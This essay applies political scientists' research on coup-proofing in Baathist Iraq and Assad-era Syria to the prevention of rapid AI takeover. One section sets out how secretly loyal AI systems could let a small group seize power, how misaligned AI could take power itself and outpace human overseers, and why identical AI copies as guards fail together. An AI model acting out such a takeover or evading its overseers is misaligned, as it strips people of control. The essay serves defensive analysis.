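# Coup-proofing and its lessons for preventing rapid takeover by AI systems

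## Coups, coup-proofing and the kinds of AI takeover in question

A coup is an illegal and open attempt by people inside the state apparatus to seize executive power. Coup-proofing is what a regime does to deter coups and defeat those that are attempted. The regime may create a second army to counterbalance the first, have security agencies watch one another, or move commanders to new posts before they gain a following. Political scientists have studied these measures for decades, mostly in states whose rulers had good reason to fear their own officers. In 2025, AI researchers drew on this literature because they were concerned that advanced AI could let a small group of people, or the AI systems themselves, take control of a government.

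### What counts as a coup

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) compared fourteen earlier studies and found that scholars disagreed about who could carry out a coup and by what means. Under their own definition, soldiers or other members of the state's elite must try to unseat the chief executive, illegally and openly. A Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008 did not attempt a coup, because his action was not illegal. The definition also excludes popular uprisings, rebel armies and foreign invasions, such as the Tanzanian invasion that removed Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, because the perpetrators must come from within the state. A coup need not involve any deaths, and most are bloodless. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who displaced Mikhail Gorbachev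 for three days in 1991 failed.

By these rules, there were 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, and 227, about half, succeeded. Coups are rarer than they were in the 1960s, but they still happen. Powell and Thyne have since recorded an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026.

Plots and rumors do not count as coup attempts, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. This makes coup-proofing harder to measure. When a security agency arrests conspirators before they move, no attempt enters the data, so it is hard to tell whether a lack of attempts reflects good detection or good deterrence.

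### Why a small group can win

Coup plotters can win with only a fraction of the armed forces behind them, because most of the state stands aside. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) takes its basic account of a coup from Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups. The plotters first infiltrate a small but critical part of the state, then use it to cut the government off from the rest. After that, they need the rest of the state to accept them quickly.

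In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. People on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of the book. Each officer therefore wants to join the side the others join. Before the coup, everyone expects everyone else to defend the government, and that expectation can hold even in an army that dislikes the government. The plotters must replace it with the opposite expectation, and Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

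Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described the usual steps of a coup in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). The plotters capture a radio station, announce that they have won, in terms modest enough to be credible, and occupy a few important buildings. When nobody contradicts them, the announcement seems confirmed. Sometimes the plotters instead gather the senior commanders, declare that all of them already support the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

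Suppose that an officer's loss is 10 if he resists a coup that succeeds (prison or worse) and 2 if he stands aside from one that fails (a stalled career). If he puts the chance of success at *p*, his average loss is 10*p* from resisting and 2(1 − *p*) from standing aside, so he resists only while *p* is below one in six. The figures are invented, and they leave out loyalty and conscience, which would raise the threshold. Still, the calculation helps explain Davidson's claim on AXRP that a tenth of an army can defeat a government that most of the army prefers, so long as the majority does not know that it is a majority. It also fits failed coups such as the one Prime Minister Mamadou Dia of Senegal attempted in 1962. Powell and Thyne note that he lost because he could not win support throughout the military.

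### The five elements of coup-proofing

By Quinlivan's count, plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Then the attempts thinned out. Part of the reason lay elsewhere: military regimes had failed to solve their countries' problems, defeat in war had cost officers their prestige, and civilian technocrats had grown more important. But the men who had taken power by coup had also learned how to stop the next one. Quinlivan found five common elements in Saudi Arabia, Syria and Iraq, the last with its several armies and rival security services:

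1. People with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler hold the posts that matter most in a coup, while the wider regime admits others on looser terms.
2. A second armed force exists in parallel to the regular military.
3. Several security agencies with overlapping jurisdictions watch the military and one another, and have separate lines of communication to the leadership.
4. The regime encourages professional expertise in the regular military.
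5. It finds the money for all of this.

Scholars have studied parallel forces more than any other element of coup-proofing. They call this practice counterbalancing, which means keeping armed forces outside the regular military's chain of command so that they can oppose the military. Each such force, whether a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia, is called a counterweight.

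Rulers need the measures on this list because there are too few people they can trust. Quinlivan calculated that a community with Iraq's age structure must number more than 70,000 to supply 10,000 men for the lower ranks of a division, even if every man aged 20 to 39 serves. A ruler's own tribe or family can fill the critical posts and perhaps a guard, but not an army, so he has to arm people he does not trust and then arrange for others to watch them.

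Scholars define coup-proofing differently. Some include higher pay and privileges that make officers content. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, excludes these, arguing that money and political influence also make an army better able to carry out a coup. Jin counts only measures that reduce that ability or make an attempt riskier.

### Attempts, successes and costs

A coup-proofing measure may reduce the number of coup attempts, or only the share that succeed. One can rise while the other falls. Imagine a country that would otherwise see ten attempts, five of them successful. The ruler creates a presidential guard, the army resents it, and attempts rise to twelve, of which only a quarter succeed. Successful coups fall from five to three, while failed ones rise from five to nine. Whether the guard helped overall depends on how much damage a failed coup does. Cross-national statistics on counterweights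 like this guard are more encouraging for the success rate than for the number of attempts.

Coup-proofing also has drawbacks. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who has studied counterbalancing at length, warned in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that resentment in the military can provoke new coup attempts, and that having several armed forces makes an attempt more likely to turn into civil war. Quinlivan sees military weakness as the main drawback, since a regime that diverts resources to its own protection cannot use its army's full strength against a foreign enemy.

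How a counterweight works also matters, and there are two possible mechanisms. First, it may make coordination harder for plotters. Commanders of a single army often meet without arousing suspicion, but the heads of rival forces seldom meet at all, as The Strategy Bridge's review of *How to Prevent Coups d'État* explains. Plotters may have to declare themselves in public before anyone has firmly agreed to join them. Second, guards and paramilitary police can spot unusual troop movements and block the way to important targets.

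The other mechanism is resistance. A presidential guard has its own reason to resist a coup, because it can expect a new regime to demote or disband it for fear that the ousted ruler might use it to fight back. If, in the earlier calculation, the guard's commander expects to lose 8 when he stands aside and the coup succeeds, his expected loss from standing aside is 2(1 − *p*) + 8*p*. He therefore resists until *p* reaches one half, whereas the ordinary officer stops at one in six.

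De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, compared the two mechanisms using cross-national data and case studies of four successful coups and twelve failed ones, and concluded that resistance accounts for most of the effect. In Gabon in 2019, by Jin's account, interior troops and the gendarmerie played a crucial part in stopping an army lieutenant's coup. In Ecuador in 2010, the police attempted a coup and the army rescued the president, as the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* recounts. De Bruin's finding matters in practice because a barrier to communication does little once plotters find another channel, while a force with its own reasons to fight may resist even after everyone else has gone along with the coup.

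### Two kinds of AI takeover

In the first kind, a few people use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or projects that build the most advanced AI as the people most likely to do this. Not all such takeovers would be coups in the strict sense, so "takeover" is the better word for the whole group. A company's chief executive is outside the state apparatus, and a president who does away with the courts and the legislature is already the sitting executive. Powell and Thyne removed 52 of these "self-coups" by sitting executives from their data.

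AI could end the shortage of trusted people. Rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, and on the cooperation of everyone else. Davidson mentioned on AXRP that a military government in Ghana eventually gave way to a more democratic one when the rest of society stopped cooperating. Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove this dependence. Institutions might replace their staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader. Someone might build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person or group. Or a few insiders might keep for themselves the AI systems that are best at hacking, strategy and weapons design. Davidson thinks it might be enough for 10 percent of the AI systems to be loyal if the other 90 percent do nothing in a constitutional crisis, much as plotters who seize a radio station rely on hesitant officers to do nothing.

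In the second kind, AI systems seize power for themselves. The danger comes from misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, and a takeover can happen without any human wanting it. The LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which announced the Forethought report, treats the two threats as closely analogous and notes that many safeguards, such as audits and the monitoring of AI activity, help against both. A coup by a person using AI can also lead to a takeover by the AI itself. The person has to trust the AI, because most humans would oppose the plan and so can't easily be enlisted to help supervise it, and a misaligned system could take power from the usurper soon afterward. But some safeguards are less useful against the second threat. For example, a rule that two officials must approve every dangerous instruction constrains a conspirator much more than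 an AI system that acts without instructions.

"Fast" means something different in each case. With people in charge, the open phase might last hours or days, as in an ordinary coup, but the preparation would change. Building a private army has always been slow and visible. Forethought argues that AI could compress years of weapons development into months and do the manufacturing without human workers who might talk. An attacker with much better hacking tools than anyone else might also disable or capture many military systems at once. Forethought was forecasting the effects of AI systems well beyond those of April 2025. A year later, the forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argued that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong offensive hacking skills, was already a sign that conspiracies could become smaller, since similar abilities would spread to other developers and reduce the number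 of people needed for a disruptive attack.

The speed of AI systems acting on their own should be compared with the reaction time of the humans who are supposed to stop them. Forethought expects that advanced systems could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. At the higher rate, a two-hour emergency meeting of human overseers gives the system the equivalent of a month to plan its next move. Many copies of one system also do not need a secret meeting or a radio broadcast to arrive at the same plan. Physical steps would still take time, but a safeguard that requires people to confer first may start too late.

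### What independence is worth

Coup-proofing relies on several guards because any one of them may fail. How much protection the extra guards add depends on whether their failures are independent, meaning that one guard's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If two guards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred (1/10 × 1/10). If they instead share every weakness, the second fails whenever the first does, so both fail one time in ten and the second guard adds no protection.

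Real cases mostly fall in between. Suppose each guard still fails one time in ten, but half of those failures come from a shared cause that disables every guard at once. Two guards then fail together about 5.3 percent of the time and three guards about 5.0 percent. Adding more guards cannot bring the figure below 5 percent, because the shared cause occurs that often. Engineers call this kind of event a common-mode failure. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) observes that components are rarely independent, if only because the same external loads act on all of them, although a spare usually helps somewhat. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in an article on nuclear security forces that Farnam Street quotes, warned that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact".

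Among human guards, the obvious shared cause of failure is a traitor. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) imagined five guards facing three attackers. If one of the five is secretly on the attackers' side, the defense is in serious trouble. With twenty guards, one traitor should make little difference, and there are enough people to require that nobody handles anything critical alone. Adding guards works because the traitor is only one person. If all twenty guards are copies of one AI model and the disloyalty comes from the model, all twenty will change sides together.

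## Iraq under the Baath: parallel armies and overlapping security agencies

The Baath, an Arab nationalist party, took power in Iraq in July 1968 in a coup it carried out with three disaffected army officers. Within two weeks it turned on them, and Saddam Hussein, who ran the party's underground security apparatus, escorted one of the three at gunpoint to a new post as ambassador to Morocco. The party had reason to act quickly, because a general had driven it from power in November 1963. Iraqi officers had also launched seven coups between 1936 and 1941, as the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge recounts in *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011).

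The new president, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, and Saddam, his deputy, purged the officer corps and packed the country's highest decision-making body with party civilians. Saddam boasted that opponents could no longer "jump on a couple of tanks and overthrow the government". The next serious attempt came from the party's own security service, whose chief, Nazim Kzar, tried to seize power in June 1973. The attempt was badly organized and had little political support, but it almost succeeded. Quinlivan attributes this to Kzar's position as the regime's only security chief. Conspirators normally have to hide from the security service, but Kzar ran it, so anyone who noticed something odd would have reported it to him. Bakr and Saddam had no rival service whose account they could compare with his.

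### Agencies that watched one another

After 1973 the regime added security agencies with overlapping duties and kept reorganizing them. The Military Security Service, for example, was a separate agency of about 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of every army formation. The larger agencies also had their own uniformed troops, with heavier weapons and transport, who could seal off and search a district.

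Quinlivan likens the result to a market in which several sellers offer security to one demanding buyer. Suppose two agencies have informers in the same tank brigade, and one of them hears officers discussing a coup. If its chief reports the talk, he gains favor. If he keeps quiet, perhaps because he sympathizes with the officers, he has to expect the other agency to report both him and them. This pressure works only if the other agency can reach the ruler directly. A minister who controlled both agencies could keep both reports to himself, which would put him in Kzar's old position.

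Competition also kept the agencies active. A ruler can accept a passive army, since an army endangers him when it moves against him, but he needs an active security service because conspirators only need it to be inattentive.

Transcripts from the war with Iran (1980–1988) show Saddam checking one source of information against another. When his generals disputed part of a report, he told them that an intelligence officer would settle the matter because the officer had been eavesdropping on their corps.

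Fear also kept the agencies' members loyal to the regime. They had taken part in its violence and could not expect mercy if they changed sides. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison, none of the 300 secret policemen and guards defending it survived.

Talmadge cites an estimate, which she calls rough but credible, that a fifth of Iraq's active labor force in 1980 served in the army or the agencies that policed and spied on the population. This surveillance also turned intelligence work inward. In a 1981 document, military intelligence complained that ordinary Iraqis believed the service watched them rather than the enemy, which made it hard to get information from them about Iran.

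### The Republican Guard

The regime also built two counterweights to the regular army. One was the Popular Army, a party militia that grew from 100,000 men in 1979 to 250,000 in 1980 and more than half a million during the war. Its men usually received about two months of training, mostly in small arms, and their units often collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

The Republican Guard was much smaller and much better. It began in the 1960s as a palace guard, and after 1968 Saddam restaffed it with Baathists and increasingly with men from his hometown, Tikrit. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the Guard was, by Quinlivan's account, a single large brigade, and Saddam at first kept it out of the fighting. He committed it in October, after the army had failed to clear the Iranian city of Khorramshahr, but he sent a unit back to Baghdad to protect the regime.

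By 1986 the Guard had about seven brigades. In March 1987 Saddam met with his commanders and senior party officials to discuss the danger of losing a defensive war of attrition. They decided to build a force that could attack, and the Guard grew to twenty-eight brigades, though Talmadge also mentions a count of twenty-five.

Saddam could not fill so large a force with people he trusted personally. Quinlivan puts Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, at about 0.1 percent of the population. Iraq had about 17 million people in 1988, so the tribe had roughly 17,000 members and perhaps 2,400 men aged 20 to 39, about a quarter of what one division needs for its lower ranks. The Guard therefore took good officers and soldiers from the regular army and recruited from many communities. It screened them in new ways and offered a wider range of rewards. The regime also closed the universities and sent their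 students into the Guard. McMahon points out in *Protecting the State* (2015) that the risk was limited because university admission had depended largely on ties to the party.

The enlarged Guard was now strong enough to threaten Saddam, so he created a Special Republican Guard to protect himself from it. Quinlivan dates this force to the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, when the regime picked reliable men from the Guard's surviving battalions. Talmadge and McMahon place it earlier, during the expansion of 1986–87, and Talmadge adds that most of its soldiers came from the original Guard, which predated the change in recruitment rules. By the late 1990s the Special Republican Guard had four brigades, the ordinary Guard six divisions and the regular army eighteen.

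### How a parallel army changes a plotter's calculation

A parallel army only has to be strong enough to fight whatever force the plotters can bring to the palace and the ministries in the first hours of a coup, even if it could not win a civil war. Iraq stationed most of its regular army on the borders and along the traditional invasion routes, but always kept part of the Republican Guard near the capital.

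A regular officer who wanted to seize Baghdad could not count on the Guard to stand aside, so he would have to plan to defeat it, and he would want several times its strength to do so. He would not command that many units himself, so he would have to win over other commanders, who would in turn have to recruit some of their subordinates. All of them would have to exchange messages while several agencies listened for such messages.

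The risk of discovery rises quickly with the number of recruits. Suppose that each person the officer approaches has an independent 5 percent chance of informing on him. With ten recruits, the chance that at least one informs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With thirty, it is about 79 percent, and the number of pairs whose conversations an agency might overhear rises from 45 to 435. The 5 percent is invented, and the real risk would vary greatly from person to person, but any fixed risk per recruit adds up in this way.

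The officer could instead try to recruit the Guard. He would then have fewer troops to defeat, but he would have to approach the people who owed the ruler most, in the city where the ruler's agents were most concentrated. Ibrahim al-Marashi and Sammy Salama, two scholars of the Iraqi military whom Talmadge cites, similarly write that plotters could either coordinate with the parallel forces and risk exposure or fight past them and risk defeat.

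Quinlivan listed professional skill among the elements of coup-proofing because he thought it made this deterrent stronger. A trained officer sees how bad the odds are and insists on detailed plans, which are easier to discover. Talmadge (2016) disagrees, arguing in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that regimes afraid of coups often hold back military skill, because officers who can coordinate a complicated attack on a foreign army can also coordinate one on the palace. Iraq before 1986 fits her account better. Saddam restricted training and let very few officers study abroad, for fear that they would return from the Soviet Union with subversive ideas.

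The system faced its hardest test in 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Regular soldiers around the southern city of Basra rose against the regime, the Kurds revolted in the north, and within six days the southern uprising had spread to Karbala, close to Baghdad. The capital stayed quiet, and its police remained at their posts. The coalition had estimated in January that the regime was keeping at least two Republican Guard brigades there, along with a mechanized division that was still forming. Many foreign observers expected a coup within months, but Saddam ruled until the American invasion of 2003. His parallel forces were part of the reason, but many people in Baghdad also owed their jobs to the regime, which controlled the food supply, and the coalition chose not to march on the city.

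### The cost on the battlefield

This protection made Iraq's military less effective in war. The Guard got new equipment first and held most of the reserves that Iraq could move quickly to a threatened front. The army at the border had to fight without these reserves until Saddam released them, and he hesitated because casualties in the Guard weakened his own defenses. In May 1986 the army captured the Iranian border town of Mehran but not the high ground around it, partly because Saddam was reluctant to commit elite troops, according to McMahon. The Iranians massed on the heights and retook the town in July.

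Divided command also caused problems. The Guard reported only to Saddam, and the Popular Army had a separate chain of command that bypassed the defense ministry. The army's chief of staff later told an interviewer that the Guard had invaded Kuwait in August 1990 without his knowledge. Army planners had not been told either, so they could do little to prepare for the war.

Other controls weakened the units from within. Talmadge examined how rulers interfere with armies' promotions, training, command and handling of information. For most of the war with Iran, Saddam used all four to prevent coups. He promoted some lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them divisions, although they had never held the commands in between. Officers referred decisions upward, leaving them to Saddam and a small staff in Baghdad. Political officers reported on commanders, frequent transfers kept commanders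 from forming ties with their men, and few people dared to pass on bad news.

The defeats of 1986 changed Saddam Hussein's mind. In February of that year the Iranians surprised the Seventh Corps on the al-Faw peninsula, at the head of the Persian Gulf. The corps fled, leaving much of its equipment behind, and other commanders took two days to send help because they thought the landing was a diversion. The Republican Guard took heavy losses on its way to the front but stopped the Iranian advance.

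Over the following year Saddam's generals persuaded him to loosen the rules for the Guard. He took its units out of the front line and had them retrained at every level from the squad to the corps, partly on full-size models of Iranian positions. An officer with a strong battlefield record took over the top command. Saddam also ended the constant transfers, recalled many of the political officers and let his commanders run their own battles. In 1988 an Iraqi force, with 60 percent of its troops from the Guard, retook al-Faw in about 36 hours. After four more offensives Iraq had recovered nearly all the territory it had lost in the previous five years, and in August Iran accepted a ceasefire.

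Talmadge's comparison is useful because Iraq had the same ruler and much the same population, culture and form of government in 1986 and 1988, so these cannot easily explain why the Guard fought so much better in 1988. But when Saddam loosened his controls on the Guard, he also gave it the best officers from other units, educated recruits and modern tanks. Kenneth Pollack, a military analyst whom Talmadge cites, also stresses that the Guard's exercises and attacks closely followed a script. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from the looser controls.

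The Guard, the army and the Popular Army kept their separate chains of command throughout, while other controls changed. This suggests that the limits on promotion, training and initiative had done more harm than the existence of a second army. The historian Danny Orbach's account of Nazi Germany in *What Coup-Proofing Will Do to Turkey's Military* (2016) offers some support for this. Hitler relied on the SS as a parallel force, on bribes to generals and on indoctrination, but he left the army well trained and mostly promoted officers on merit. The army fought well under these milder measures, but they did not prevent German officers from trying to kill him and seize power in July 1944.

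Researchers disagree about why Saddam was willing to strengthen the Guard. McMahon argues that a ruler can either weaken his soldiers or make them less willing to rebel, and that the more loyal he makes them, the less he has to weaken them. On this view, Saddam gave the Guard good weapons and freedom of action because its members had ties to his regime. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, puts more weight on his changing view of the threats he faced. By 1986 he saw Iran as more dangerous than his own officers. Soon after the ceasefire, he removed much of the leadership that had won the Guard's victories. This supports Talmadge's explanation, because he would have had little reason to remove those men if he had been sure of their loyalty.

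### Evidence from other wars

Comparisons across countries support this. *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) compared data on coup-proofing with the outcomes of battles between states and found that the more a country coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the worse it fought. Pilster and Böhmelt argue that coup-proofing harms soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder to coordinate different units. Because the measure is relative, two heavily coup-proofed armies may be evenly matched, as Iraq and Iran were for much of their war.

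Other studies examined relations between governments and their armed forces more broadly. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long attributed much of democracies' apparent advantage in war to other traits that often accompany democracy, including harmonious civil-military relations. In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge (2018) used thirteen questions about each country to test whether troubled civil-military relations are associated with defeat. One question was whether the country had an internal intelligence service to watch the regular army, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*. Narang and Talmadge concluded that such nonmaterial factors matter to the outcome of wars.

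Such statistics cannot fully separate coup-proofing from the conditions that lead to it. A government with weak institutions is more likely to fear its officers, and may also supply its troops badly or lack competent staff. Comparisons within one army, like Talmadge's, avoid part of this problem.

Distance from the capital is one reason units of the same army may differ in effectiveness. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that government troops generally fight less effectively the farther they are from the capital, and that the strength of this effect depends on how heavily the regime counterbalances. The cases suggest that distance can hurt or help a unit. Saddam kept his best-equipped troops close to Baghdad, so remote units had to do without them. But a remote unit is also less of a coup threat, and Orbach notes that South Vietnam's government exempted some units from its usual controls for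 that reason. According to Talmadge, South Vietnam's 1st Division, which had better promotion and training practices than the rest of the army, fought about as well as the North Vietnamese in several of the war's major battles.

### The condition behind the strategy

Saddam's forces could check one another because each had its own commanders, and those commanders had different things to lose. A Guard officer owed his pay and privileges to the regime, while most of the regular army's soldiers were Shia, a group that the regime had largely shut out of power. The Guard and the Popular Army each reported to Saddam without going through the defense ministry, and the Military Security Service was a separate agency. A plotter who won over one commander therefore gained only that commander's force and still had to deal with all the others. If a single officer had commanded several of these forces,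 or a single service had supplied all of Saddam's information about them, Saddam would have been nearly as exposed as he and Bakr were to Kzar in June 1973, even with the same number of forces.

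## Syria under the Assads: rival forces from 1970 to the collapse of 2024

Before 1970, Syria was one of the most coup-prone states in the world. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups there between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. Under colonial rule, France had recruited its Syrian officers mainly from religious and ethnic minorities. After independence, officers from these minorities and from the Sunni Muslim majority plotted with and against one another for two decades. Kurdish officers lost their influence after a coup in 1954, and Sunni officers lost theirs after the Baath party's coup in 1963. In 1966, Druze and Isma'ili officers helped two generals from the Alawite minority take power, but lost their own positions within a few years. In November 1970, one of the two generals, Hafez al-Assad, removed the other without bloodshed. He and his son Bashar then ruled for 54 years.

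The Alawites, who come from the mountains of the northwest, made up about 12 percent of the population. This gave Assad far more potential loyalists than Saddam had in his tribe, but too few to hold the country by themselves. About 14 of every 1,000 Syrians were Alawite men aged 20 to 39, and Quinlivan estimates that keeping order by force during an internal conflict can take 20 men per 1,000 people. Assad therefore gave Alawites the posts closest to him and filled much of the army with other Syrians.

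### The forces around Damascus

By early 1984 four forces in or near the capital were strong enough to matter in a coup:

| Force | Commander | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Companies | Rifaat al-Assad, the president's brother | Guarded airfields and government buildings; four brigades by 1982 |
| Special Forces | Ali Haydar | Commandos who had grown into a parallel army |
| Republican Guard | Adnan Makhluf | Protected the president |
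| 3rd Armored Division | Shafiq Fayyad | The regular army's "anti-coup" division, based near the capital |

The Defense Companies were the largest of these forces in Damascus. MERIP's *Cadres, Guns and Money* (1985) gives their strength as 50,000 men, while Time's *His Brother's Keeper* gives 15,000 men and 280 tanks. The lower troop figure better fits a force of four brigades.

Several intelligence services worked alongside these forces, and the main ones all operated at home and abroad. Assad usually telephoned his subordinates himself. According to a biographer whom Quinlivan quotes, perhaps only three or four security chiefs were allowed to call him.

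### The newest tanks in 1973

These arrangements weakened Syria's regular army, much as similar ones weakened Iraq's. Shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the Soviet Union sent each of them several hundred new T-62 tanks. Egypt gave its T-62s to brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the offensive, but Syria gave its own to the 1st and 3rd Divisions and the Republican Guard. Three Syrian infantry divisions made the first assault without them.

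Those three divisions had the advantage of surprise and a carefully scripted plan. Most of the T-62s joined the battle later, when surprise was lost and the Syrians were desperately trying to break through. The Guard sent only one brigade into a battle fought by whole divisions. It seems to have lost many of its T-62s on the third day, when two of its battalions attacked on their own.

Fear of a coup may not have been the only reason for this deployment. Syrian commanders planned to send the better-equipped divisions through any gap the first assault opened, which is a normal use of a reserve. But Syria kept the same priorities when it later bought T-72 tanks. The Defense Companies and the Republican Guard got them first, followed by the 1st and 3rd Divisions, whose old T-62s went to the troops facing Israel.

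### The succession crisis of 1984

In August 1983 the CIA's *Syria* concluded that a single brigade from outside Damascus could no longer carry out a coup, though such coups had been common in the 1950s. The agency's analysts saw the greatest danger to Assad among his fellow Alawites, but they judged his inner circle loyal and thought the Assad brothers' public differences were largely for show.

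Three months later Assad had a heart attack. He appointed a committee to run the state and left Rifaat off it. Rifaat was already seeking army officers' support as his brother's successor. According to Abdul Halim Khaddam, then the foreign minister, most of the officers who visited him pledged their support, but Makhluf and the head of military intelligence, Ali Duba, refused. In Khaddam's account, as related by Hamidi (2024) in *When Hafez al-Assad fell ill, Rifaat acted as a “legitimate heir”*, the Defense Companies controlled the main roads into Damascus. Military intelligence therefore smuggled anti-tank weapons to the Republican Guard, and the army moved several divisions to the outskirts to surround Rifaat's men. Khaddam was Rifaat's opponent and may have exaggerated the danger, but other accounts also describe a city divided between hostile forces.

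On the night of February 26, 1984, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard took up positions in Damascus, with part of the 3rd Armored Division in support. For almost five weeks they faced the Defense Companies. The two sides skirmished, and some shots landed near the presidential palace, but neither launched a full attack.

If the Defense Companies had been the only strong force in the capital, Rifaat could probably have taken the palace and the radio station in a night. Instead, he would have had to fight two other elite forces in the streets and then an armored division. He also could not persuade the country that he had won while his brother's troops visibly held part of the city.

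The delay helped the president, who was recovering. In March he named Rifaat one of three vice presidents, a post with little power. The sheikhs of one Alawite community reportedly ordered their followers to leave the Defense Companies. Officers who had promised to support Rifaat when his brother seemed to be dying now had less reason to keep their word.

On March 30 Rifaat ordered his troops into Damascus in force. According to the memoirs of the defense minister, Mustafa Tlass, cited in Al Majalla's *Rifaat Assad's death in exile is justice denied*, Assad then drove to his brother's headquarters without guards, after instructing Tlass to attack if he did not return within an hour. "Here I stand… I am the regime," he told Rifaat, who backed down.

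*1982 - 1987 Political Developments*, part of the Library of Congress history in Country Studies, describes how the short peace ended in early May with a second bid for power, when Assad suffered a relapse and Rifaat's men surrounded the broadcasting stations in the capital. In the northern city of Latakia, the Defense Companies fought the Special Forces for a week, and nine officers and about 200 soldiers died. A war between Alawite units in the Alawites' home province could have destroyed the regime both sides wanted to control.

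On May 28 Assad sent Rifaat to Moscow, along with Haydar and Fayyad, who had defended the presidency against him. Exiling only his brother would have left the two generals in the capital with victorious troops and no rival of similar strength. Al Majalla reports that Rifaat went into exile with a payment of about $500 million, mostly from a Libyan loan. While the three men were away, Assad cut the Defense Companies to 10,000 men, by MERIP's count, and moved many of their soldiers to other units. The rest eventually became an ordinary army division. Haydar and Fayyad returned within months. In August, the Christian Science Monitor's *Hafez Assad, back in control in Syria* reported that most of those involved had their old jobs back, but MERIP reports that Assad demoted Fayyad and transferred his loyalists.

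### Fewer coups, but the same risk?

The danger in 1984 came from the force that Assad had created to prevent coups, and he survived because he had created others. His officers may have remained as willing to overthrow him as before. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, by Albrecht, examines coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups became rarer over that period, but a ruler's risk of falling to one during his time in office stayed constant, even in coup-proofed autocracies. Albrecht concludes that coup-proofing stops one coup from setting off the next and gives the ruler more years in power, but does not make officers less inclined to attempt a coup. They tend to attempt one just after a change of ruler or when a long-serving ruler has become a lame duck, and they succeed more often when the top military leadership supports them.

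Coups can become rarer even if each ruler remains just as likely to be overthrown eventually. Suppose that every ruler has a 30 percent chance of eventually falling to a coup. A country whose rulers last five years each has ten of them in half a century and can expect three coups, while a country whose rulers last 25 years has two and can expect 0.6. The figures are invented, but they show that rulers gain a great deal by delaying a coup. The longer reigns cut a ruler's risk in any one year by about four fifths, so calling coup-proofing a "myth" seems too strong.

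Syria fits Albrecht's account of timing well, and fits a constant risk of a coup less well. Rifaat moved when his brother Hafez appeared to be dying, after the regime's precautions had held for thirteen years. Hafez ruled for another sixteen years, and Bashar took power after his death in 2000 without a coup, although a change of ruler is one of the two moments when Albrecht expects trouble. A single country cannot settle the question, and nobody can directly observe the intentions of officers who never act.

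Comparisons between regimes that coup-proof and regimes that do not are also likely to be biased. *Coup Risk, Coup-Proofing Strategy, and Leader Survival* argues that leaders do less to weaken their armies when the risk of a coup is high, because officers can threaten to strike first. Assad's behavior is consistent with this, since he broke up the Defense Companies only after Rifaat had left the country. If most leaders act this way, coup-proofed regimes were often safer to begin with, and a simple comparison will make coup-proofing look more effective than it is. Albrecht found no lower risk despite this likely bias, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

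### Eleven days in 2024

Bashar al-Assad kept the favored units and the competing intelligence services. His regime survived the civil war that began in 2011 with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. In 2020, an agreement between Russia and Turkey froze the front lines. On November 27, 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from Idlib, in the northwest. They hoped to gain ground in the north and perhaps take Aleppo, Syria's second city. By December 8 they held Damascus, and Assad had fled to Russia.

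New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 rebels faced at least 60,000 government troops. Much of its detail comes from one anonymous senior officer, an Alawite who served in the joint command for Aleppo. Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024) also describes an army whose soldiers mostly went home. It draws on a dozen sources and on documents from an abandoned intelligence office.

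The 30th Division, which held the front west of Aleppo, collapsed first. One of its regiments fell by midday on November 27 and another soon afterward. Some small units fought. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* notes that many captains died, but none of the regiment or brigade commanders on that front did. Aleppo fell on November 29. More than 6,000 soldiers waited at an air base east of the city for orders to form a new line. When the orders came, nobody could find their commander, Saleh al-Abdullah of the 25th Division, and the men scattered.

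The hardest fighting took place farther south, near Hama, where Suhail al-Hassan, who had replaced Abdullah on December 2, commanded the government forces. Syria Revisited found reports of reinforcements by then from only two formations, the 25th and 4th Divisions. During the battle, several commanders received orders to withdraw while Hassan received orders to hold, and Syrian battalions briefly fought each other because of the conflicting orders. Hama fell on December 5.

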